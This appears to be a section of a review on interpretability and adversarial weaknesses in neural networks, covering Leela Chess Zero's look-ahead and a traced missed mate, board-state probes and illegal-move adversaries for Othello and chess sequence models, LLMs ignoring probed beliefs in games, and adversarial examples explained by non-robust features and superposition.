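The method can't find a concept that the engine lacks, because it starts from the engine's own activations and preferences. But its teaching test would be useful for studying exploits. If a network loses because it has a poor version of some concept, training it on a few positions chosen for that concept should improve its play in new positions more than training it on the same number of random positions. The tests of KataGo's defences mostly lacked such a comparison.

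### What one pass through the network computes

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Its recent networks are transformers that treat each square as a separate item, and their attention heads copy information between squares. The policy network can play at grandmaster level without search.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that this network represents moves beyond the one it is about to play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to longer sequences, counting both players' moves. Cruz took puzzles with one winning line and made a second version of each board, with a small change that made the winning first move wrong. Cruz then used activation patching, copying activations from the changed board into the original one square at a time, which showed which squares the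 network's choice depended on.

In the middle layers, the destination square of the third move, which is the player's second, often mattered, although no piece had moved there yet. In many puzzles, the fifth move's square mattered too. The seventh move seemed close to the limit, since probes could locate its square more often than in a network with random weights, but not reliably.

Much of this depends on particular attention heads. Head 12 in layer 12 carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first. It has its largest effect when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, as when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines. No single head has a strong effect in puzzles where the first three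 moves all go to different squares.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing a square in one line generally made the network more likely to choose the other, even when the square belonged to the third move. So the probability of a move depends on the alternatives as well as on the move itself.

Cruz can't say whether the network plans or matches very elaborate patterns. The choice of puzzles is a bigger limitation for studying failures, because the main set contains only puzzles that Leela can solve. Still, the results suggest where to look for mistakes. If the network uses these heads to look ahead, it should fail more often on the move patterns to which they respond weakly.

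### Failures without a known cause

Researchers often can't tell whether a chess engine's evaluation of a position is right, because they have nothing stronger than the engine to check it against. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr avoided this problem in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) by comparing Leela's evaluations with each other. If two positions must have the same value and Leela gives them different ones, at least one evaluation is wrong.

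They used four kinds of comparison:

- A position and its mirror image with the colours swapped should be equally good for the player to move.
- A position without pawns or castling rights should keep its value when someone rotates or reflects the board, because only pawns and castling give the board a direction.
- A position with one legal move should have the same value before and after that move.
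- A position should also keep its value after the move that the engine itself recommends as best.

Leela's estimates for the two positions in a pair were usually close, but in some pairs they were far apart. Such a pair proves that there is an error but doesn't identify the concept responsible. A board and its rotated copy are equivalent in chess, so researchers could start by comparing the activations on matching squares and looking for the layer where the two evaluations separate.

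### A checkmate at 28.8%

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced one mistake through BT4, a version of Leela, which they ran without search. BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles with a mate in one move and 70.7% of 5,000 puzzles with a mate in five.

In the analysed position, White's queen on h3 can capture a pawn on h7, next to Black's king. This is checkmate because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend the pawn. BT4 gave this move, Qxh7+, a probability of only 28.8%. It gave the highest probability, 35.8%, to fxg7+, in which a pawn takes the knight, and 26.1% to Qxd7.

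To find out why, Lin and colleagues approximated each part of the network with sparse features. For the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every square separately, they trained a transcoder, which computes

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁) and ŷ = W₂z + b₂.

Here *x* is the MLP's input at one square, and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 feature activations and sets the others to zero. Each feature has a matching column of W₂, which is the direction that the feature adds to the network's activations.

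For attention they used a counterpart called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each Lorsa feature is a tiny attention head that produces a single number at each square:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that square *i* pays to square *j*. Since the total is a sum over squares, a researcher can see where the information came from. Three Lorsa features on h7, for example, drew on the bishop's square, d3.

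Both approximations are imperfect, and at worst they explain only a little over 60% of the variance in the output they replace. But the features are often easy to interpret. Lin and colleagues checked a selection of them against rules of chess. When a feature for the squares an enemy rook defends along its row was active, it was right 99.3% of the time. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found features for forks, pins and other tactics in a related network that predicts human moves, and tied each one to particular squares. They describe these results as preliminary.

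To test a feature, Lin and colleagues added α times its contribution to the activations. Setting α to −1 removes that contribution, and a value of −2 reverses it.

Some of the results show that the network represents the facts that make Qxh7+ checkmate, and that its choice of move depends on them. When the researchers copied the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. When they instead stopped the three bishop features from drawing on d3, it fell to 23.4%.

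The surprising result involved White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. The researchers first took the pawn off the board, then put it back and removed a single feature at g2 that detects the player's own pawns.

| Position | Qxh7+ (checkmate) | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Without the g2 pawn | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| With the pawn, but without the feature that detects it | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

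Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrates defensive considerations, and they call this "defensive fixation". They argue that with the pawn in place, the network treats White's queen as protected and White's king as safe, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. Of the four faults, this would be an outweighed concept, because the network detects the mate but gives more weight to something else.

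### Does the network overrate defence?

The g2 pawn plays no part in the checkmate, but it strongly affects the alternative moves because it guards the queen on h3 and shields White's king. After fxg7+, Black's rook can recapture on g7. Without the pawn, that capture may also give check along the open column while White's queen is unprotected. Removing the pawn therefore changes the real value of fxg7+, so the two boards don't form a good minimal pair.

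The probabilities support the same conclusion. The legal moves other than the checkmate, fxg7+ and Qxd7 had a combined probability of 9.3% before the pawn's removal and about 7.4% after it, so they can serve as a baseline. Relative to them, the checkmate became about 4 times as likely, while fxg7+ became about 110 times less likely and Qxd7 about 34 times less likely. Most of the change therefore comes from the drop in the two rival moves. Lin and colleagues' results help explain how this can happen. Across a large sample of positions, the 100 most influential features for the network's first choice overlapped by an average of only 7% with the 100 for its second, so an intervention can weaken one move while largely sparing another.

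This suggests a simpler explanation. Leela's value output, like KataGo's, learns to predict who wins, so an immediate checkmate counts the same as a certain win ten moves later. If fxg7+ and Qxd7 also win easily while the pawn is there, training does little to favor the mate, and the network can spread its probability over all three moves without winning less often. Without the pawn, the alternatives may become blunders, leaving the mate as the only good move. A conventional engine could settle this quickly by evaluating all three moves on both boards.

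The experiment on the pawn feature adds less than its striking result suggests. The feature sits in the first layer and matched the player's own pawns perfectly in the researchers' check. Removing it at g2 amounts to hiding the pawn from most of the network, so it should have nearly the same effect as taking the pawn off the board. The match therefore shows how the network detects the pawn, but not what it does with that information.

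Evidence for the fixation has to come from the intermediate steps, where the effects are small. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature, active in queen exchanges, by 37%. Lin and colleagues take this later feature as a sign that the queen is protected, but its correlation with actual protection is only 0.52. When they suppressed it directly with α = −2, the probability of the checkmate rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature. The probability of Qxd7 also rose, by 2.0 points, so the weakening of this feature does not explain why hiding the pawn almost eliminated that move.

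A second test examined a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen. After the pawn feature was removed, this feature disappeared from g2 and appeared on g7. Copying its original activation to g7 on the unaltered board lowered fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%. That drop is in the expected direction but accounts for little of the collapse.

Small effects don't refute the explanation, because the network may spread one function over many features. The three bishop features seem to work like this. Stopping their input from d3 lowered the checkmate's percentage by about 5 points, but subtracting twice their contribution lowered it to 0.7%. But an intervention that strong can push the network into states that no real position produces, so it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects normal play. The chain from the pawn to the neglected mate remains plausible, though only one end of it has been measured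 well.

The diagnosis also rests on one position. In the other cases that Lin and colleagues examine in detail, BT4 finds a good move. They didn't use the diagnosis to build a defence or look for other positions in which a safe king hides a checkmate. Search would probably correct the mistake at once, because a move with a probability of 28.8% is among the first it tries, and it detects that the game is over. KataGo's rings are different because the capture comes several moves after the error.

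BT4's puzzle results offer a better test. A failure rate of 0.4% on 20,000 puzzles means about 80 missed mates. If the network overrates defence, White's king should be safer in these positions than in similar ones that BT4 solves. Weakening the features for defence should also make BT4 play the mate, even where the alternatives don't win. If the network simply doesn't distinguish between winning moves, most of its wrong answers should win too.

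The two explanations also imply different repairs. If the engine focuses too much on defence, extra training on mates with a safe king should fix the problem, and the same number of mates with an exposed king should help much less. If it makes no distinction between faster and slower wins, the training objective would need to change, for example by adding a small bonus for winning sooner.

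## Board-game sequence models: accurate board probes and illegal moves

AlphaZero and Leela receive the position of every piece as input. A sequence model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can learn a board game just by predicting the next move in written game records, without being given the board or the rules. If a probe can recover the board from the model's activations, the model has probably computed it from the moves. Failures are also easier to identify than in chess engines, because an ordinary program can check whether a move is legal.

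### An Othello board that nobody supplied

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a reader has to track every colour change to know the current board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

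Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below about 25%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. The linear probes for colour failed because a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true, and no linear probe can read a combination of that kind. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

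Both groups also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations from the fourth layer onwards until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations.

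This is strong evidence that the rest of the network uses the board representation, because the edit changes one fact about the board and the predictions change as the rules require.

### Chess from game records

Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment with chess, using 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The larger of two models, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. That baseline is high partly because many squares are empty.

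For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the written record unchanged. Judged against a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the model's moves were legal without the edit, mostly because the model kept moving the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92.0%.

Not moving the deleted piece could by itself improve this measure a lot, but the edit also had some of the wider effects that a missing piece should have. Only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only once the piece was gone, such as moves onto its square. The edit was imprecise, though, because it also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

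Karvonen found that the players' skill can also be read from the model's activations. When a game began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. Adding a direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%, possibly because the random moves look like weak play and lead the model to predict more weak moves. If so, the model is able to play these positions better than it normally does, but its low estimate of the players' skill prevents it.

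The board can be read from networks of more than one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

### One board or many local rules

A model may still use an unreliable procedure to produce an accurate internal board. The opposing view is that Othello-GPT has no general method for following the game, only a large collection of local rules that are usually right. Roughly, one such rule in its first two layers marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played at A4. The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers then have to correct it.

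The architecture makes something like this likely. Updating the board after every move would take up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't use the board it computed after one move as the starting point for the next. It therefore has to combine evidence from all the moves at once.

They also found that the network doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Perhaps simpler cues are enough once the board is nearly full, because most empty squares are then legal. Yet editing the board representation still works in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board as well.

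A collection of local checks can be exact, and a program that tested every square at once would look much like such a collection. Security depends on whether the checks have gaps. If they do, the model only approximates the concept, and an opponent who looks for the gaps should find them even if the model is almost always right on ordinary games.

### Opponents that play only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built such opponents for chess. They first defined what it would take for a model to have learned the rules. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations after a sequence of moves *s*, and m(s) the continuation that the model chooses. The model is sound if

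m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence *s* with at least one legal continuation.

A sound model never breaks the rules, though it doesn't have to produce every legal game. One illegal move proves that a model is unsound, but a model may still be unsound after any number of legal moves.

They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six training sets and four objectives. Three of the sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

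The standard objective was to predict the next part of the game record. An alternative taught the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. For each objective, Balogh and Jelasity also trained a version with a joint probe, a linear board probe on the last layer that is trained at the same time as the network. The probe's errors also change the network's weights, so the network learns to make the board easy for the probe to read.

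On new games, the models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each model then played Black against several adversaries that made only legal moves. The strongest one looks at every legal move *a* and chooses the one that maximises

max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies *b*,

where M is the probability that the model gives to a reply. It thus looks one move ahead for the position in which some illegal reply is most likely. Another adversary chooses the move after which the board probe makes the largest error. If the model depends on the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should lead to illegal moves.

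Every model played 1,000 games against each adversary, starting from openings in its own training set. An adversary won if the model made an illegal move or announced the end of a game that wasn't over. These are the results for two models trained on 10 million random games with the standard objective:

| Adversary's choice of move | Wins without joint probe | Wins with joint probe |
|---|---|---|
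| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| Maximises the board probe's error | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| The model's least likely legal move | 51.6% | 39.4% |
| The model's most likely legal move | 17.2% | 19.2% |

The model without the joint probe made legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it made 50 moves. The strongest adversary made it fail in 97.2% of games. Like the attacks on KataGo, this attack works by steering the game towards positions that ordinary tests rarely include.

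The result also holds for other set-ups. When the model chose at random among its four most likely options instead of always taking the top one, the strongest adversary still won 95.8% of games. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, and on the same training set the strongest adversary's win rate was 97.9%.

### What the failures consist of

Illegal moves account for 44.5 percentage points of the 97.2%, and false endings for 50.2. All the random games in the training set ended according to the rules, so the model can't have learned from resignations to end games early.

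The same breakdown shows that the board-probe attack's lower score than random play is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe's board hardly matters. Illegal moves and false endings account for 51.6 of the probe attack's 54.1 points, but only 25.7 of random play's 67.3. The rest of random play's wins may have more to do with game length. The training games had at most 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity report that many models suddenly become extremely unreliable beyond that point. Games against random play averaged 106.5 moves after the opening, compared with 43.9 for the probe attack.

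The probe attack produced illegal moves in 13.4% of games and random play in 9.3%, even though the random games were more than twice as long. Confusing the probe is therefore somewhat associated with illegal moves. But searching directly for illegal replies was much more effective, producing illegal moves in 44.5% of games.

The collapse after 150 moves is a different kind of failure. Balogh and Jelasity take it as a sign that the models have no abstract board that works regardless of the number of moves played. But the GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for later places were never trained, so the collapse may reveal little about how the models represent chess.

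A model can make an illegal move even when it represents the board correctly. Trying to move a piece from an empty square suggests that the model has lost track of the pieces. But across all the models, some of the most common errors involved a piece that was there but couldn't legally move, for example because the king was in check and the piece couldn't help. To avoid these errors, a model has to track where the pieces are and also work out which attacks they create, which the board probe doesn't measure.

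### A better board without better moves

Joint training improved the probe as intended. For the model trained on 10 million random games, a probe fitted after training classified 95.5% of squares correctly, or 88.1% excluding the empty squares it correctly recognised. With joint training, both figures rose to 100.0%. But the strongest adversary won about as often as before, and the share of legal moves on test games changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

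The illegal moves themselves support the same conclusion. Balogh and Jelasity checked moves from the probe attack against the board predicted by the probe. Their text and table caption describe the resulting ratio in opposite ways, but only the caption fits their conclusion. If the caption is right, only 5.1% of the jointly trained model's illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, and the other 94.9% were illegal there too.

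They also compared the gradients of two errors at the last layer, the probe's error on the board and the model's error on the next move. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the layer's activations would increase that error fastest. A small step against the board error's gradient reduces the board error and changes the move error in proportion to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The average value of 1 − cos θ was between 0.966 and 1.000 for every model, so cos θ averaged between 0 and about 0.03. Two random directions in this layer's 768-dimensional space are typically about as close to perpendicular. A slightly more accurate board representation at the last layer would therefore barely affect the model's next prediction.

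This explains how joint training can make the probe accurate without improving the moves. The extra objective rewards the network for storing the board in its last layer, but not for using it to choose moves, so the network can store the board in directions that don't affect the output. In terms of the four faults, the concept would be unused. A developer who saw the probe reach 100.0% could easily conclude that the model had become safer, even though it was as easy to exploit as before.

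### Unfamiliar openings

Models trained on large sets of strong games looked much safer at first. Against the model trained on Lichess games with the standard objective, the strongest adversary won only about 39% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model mostly avoids difficult positions. It has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it gives high probability to only a few moves and tends to keep the game in positions like those it was trained on.

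They tested this by starting games with random legal moves that were not in the training data. The strongest adversary won 66.7% of games after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Even an opponent playing at random won 49.5% after the longest openings, up from 10.7%. The model's apparent knowledge of the rules depended heavily on positions being similar to those it usually receives, much as KataGo's evaluation of groups does.

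Joint training seems to have helped a little. After 60 random moves, the strongest adversary won 79.7% of games against the jointly trained version, and random play won 34.3%. With 1,000 games per result, the differences between the two versions are too large to be chance variation between games, though they could come from chance differences between two training runs. They are small compared with the remaining weakness, but they are some evidence that the joint probe affected the choice of move.

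### How the earlier interventions fit

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by a probe plays no causal role in most of their models. Their tests examined something different from the experiments in which editing the board changed the moves, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The most important difference between these studies is which layer they examined. Balogh and Jelasity fitted all their probes to the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its output. If earlier layers had already used the board to choose a move, the last layer would no longer have to use it. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16 in one model and layer 6 of 8 in the other, and Li and colleagues started their edits at the fourth layer. A gradient at the last layer can't show what the network did with the board before then. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't edit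 the board representation in their own models and check whether the moves changed, which would have been the most direct comparison.

Li and colleagues chose their test positions without looking for ones where the network fails, so their results show only that the network's internal board usually affects its moves. An adversary looks for the exceptions, where the network may compute the board correctly but apply a faulty rule to it, or where a cue that bypasses the board may determine the move. The unreachable Othello boards were a severe test, but Li and colleagues didn't select them for being hard for the network.

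The experiments are therefore compatible if the networks usually, but not always, use their representation of the board. To find out what goes wrong, researchers could probe every layer for the board state when a model is about to make an illegal move. If the middle layers represent the board correctly, researchers could strengthen that representation and see whether the illegal move disappears. If it does, something else had outweighed the representation. If nothing changes, the later layers were probably not using it, at least in the form that the probe reads.

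All of these models are tiny compared with current chatbots, and each was trained on a single game. A large model trained on many kinds of text may not have the same gaps.

### Language models that don't act on what they represent

In games with hidden information, probes can also test whether a model represents probabilities. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2 model on about two million simulated poker hands. A probe with a hidden layer identified the type of hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time, and a similar probe's estimates of the chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values. They didn't change the activations, so the results don't show that the model uses either concept. The first probe may also have used its hidden layer to work out the type of hand from the cards.

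Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train general-purpose language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move in tic-tac-toe. Before training, the models found it at most 8.0% of the time, even when the researchers imposed the required answer format. Afterwards they found it between 27% and 76% of the time, but probes for concepts such as the strategic situation scored almost the same as before. Play improved a great deal without the concepts becoming easier to read, the reverse of what joint probe training did in chess.

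Nagar and Tan also gave the models boards that no legal game can produce. Probes separated these perfectly from legal boards at every layer tested, but the models kept playing as usual. This is a clear case of information that probes can read but that doesn't affect behaviour. It isn't surprising, since nothing in training rewarded the models for treating impossible boards differently.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied the larger models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for every combination. The model has to infer the opponent's fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time, from earlier rounds. The other games are a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify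 the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" for the estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe reads from a model's activations. In four of five tests, these estimates were more accurate than the models' direct answers. To measure how much the models used them, the researchers calculated the best action for each internal belief in the A-or-B game and compared its expected score with that of the model's own play. Acting on the internal belief would have done better in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

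The opponent's strategy is the easiest of the hidden facts to estimate, so this result needs some care. The strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A, and a simple predictor that used only the information in the prompt did almost as well as the probe. The models may therefore be failing to use a visible pattern in the prompt rather than a deeper conclusion of their own. But they also scored lower than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates, so the problem isn't confined to information that only a probe can find.

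In around 70% of trials, pushing the models' activations towards a different belief in this game moved their choices closer to those they made when that belief was true. Chance would give 50%. The belief therefore has some influence, but it competes with other factors, including the name of the action. When the best choice according to the belief was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the models preferred the letter itself. At least part of the failure therefore seems to occur because the models represent the belief but other factors outweigh it.

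Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a much stronger effect on the models' choices and partly corrected the preference for A, but it didn't consistently improve their scores across the three games. Newer models do better but still have the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reopened when Sobotka and colleagues added a third action.

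## Image classifiers: adversarial inputs without a missing concept

Most of the exploits described so far involve a mistake that a person can name, such as treating a doomed group of stones as safe. In the best-known attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier's answer switches from "dog" to "cat". The classifier labels the original photograph correctly, so it has some working concept of a dog.

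Projected gradient descent is a standard way to find such a change. The attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error fastest, makes part of that change, trims the total change to stay within a fixed limit, and repeats. These changes may exist because classifiers rely on real patterns in the images that people don't notice, or because networks store so many features in so few dimensions that the features interfere with each other. Both explanations compete with the idea of a faulty concept.

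### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the first explanation. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from an image *x*. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

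E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.1 in the direction of the label. The sign of a single pixel gives the right label only about 54% of the time. But the sum of all the pixels averages 100 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.2 in the wrong direction, which is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the average shifts to −100 and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

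Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and picked a wrong target class for most of them. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a photograph that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They repeated the experiment with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

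| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from faint visible traces of the target class that the alterations added. A follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. They can't explain the result with fixed targets. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call ordinary dogs cats and score worse than guessing. The 43.7% must therefore come mostly from patterns that the alterations added and that also occur in normal photographs of the target class.

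This also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks designed for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

If non-robust features cause the error, the network need not lack the concept of a dog. The ears and muzzle still count in favour of "dog", but the altered patterns count more heavily in favour of "cat". Using these patterns is correct by the standard of the network's training, although people, who can't see them, think it should ignore them.

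Some attacks do not fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran altered images in ways that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on these images does not learn to classify normal ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from attacks that add or remove features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that vulnerability can have other causes.

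### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition may be one of those other causes. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has to store five features, A to E. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

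If only B is on, at strength 1, its own readout is 1, and the readout of each neighbour is cos 72° = 0.309. A threshold of 0.4 would remove this interference. Now suppose that B and E, the two neighbours of A, are both on at strength 1:

| Feature | Angle | True strength | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0 | 0.618 |
| B | 72° | 1 | 0.191 |
| C | 144° | 0 | −0.500 |
| D | 216° | 0 | −0.500 |
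| E | 288° | 1 | 0.191 |

A is off but has the highest readout, and the threshold now hides the two features that are on. A later layer could not correct this, because the activations are exactly those that A would produce alone at a strength of 0.618.

This arrangement can still be useful, because the network gains three extra features and problems are rare on ordinary data. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the others, B and E are on together for only one input in 400. But an attacker can always choose an input where both are on.

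In larger layers the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are more of them to exploit. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 makes a change of length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The target's readout rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the attacker had raised the target itself by 1. The change would look like noise to a person because it consists of a hundred small, unrelated adjustments.

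Of the four faults, this is an approximated concept, because the readout for A is accurate on ordinary inputs but wrong on a rare combination. Unlike a badly learned rule, the readout may be the best one that fits into the network's dimensions, in which case further training on ordinary data would not improve it.

### Packing and vulnerability

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the link on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When features are active less often, the networks pack more of them into each dimension. As packing increased, vulnerability to attacks one-tenth the size of a typical input more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Training the networks on attacks reduced the packing, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers were hesitant to say how much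 of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with 30 networks that each store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Using a stronger attack, they again found that vulnerability rose as networks packed more features into each dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. After adversarial training, the networks packed fewer features into each dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

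Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18, a real image classifier. No one has a way to set the amount of packing in a real network, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They measured packing indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the network's activations. For a given number of active features, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better. They take this as a sign of less packing and say they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

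The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one way to explain the result without attributing the vulnerability to superposition. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust patterns has fewer patterns to represent, so its activations should be easier to reconstruct. Superposition would then decrease as a side effect of robustness.

Another of their measurements fits superposition more directly. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated an average of 126 sparse features, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. An attack that works by activating many interfering features should have this effect. But an autoencoder may need more features to describe any unfamiliar input. A weaker, one-step attack also raised the count only to 128. Images with random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

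*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that packing features into a few dimensions can by itself make a network vulnerable. It uses an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network has to compress all this evidence into a few dimensions before it answers.

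When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Non-robust features can't explain these drops when the evidence for each class varies independently. Changing the evidence for a third class then doesn't affect which of two other classes has more evidence, but it can still change the choice between them in a network with fewer dimensions than classes.

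Packing can also explain why attacks transfer. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the evidence was correlated so that the classes had a natural circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The paper's headline result is less informative. Stevinson and colleagues show that the most effective small change for turning class *j* into class *k* is proportional to

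Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. The attacks that projected gradient descent found were close to this prediction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. But in a linear network like theirs, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. A method that follows gradients should find something close to it whether or not the network packs its features.

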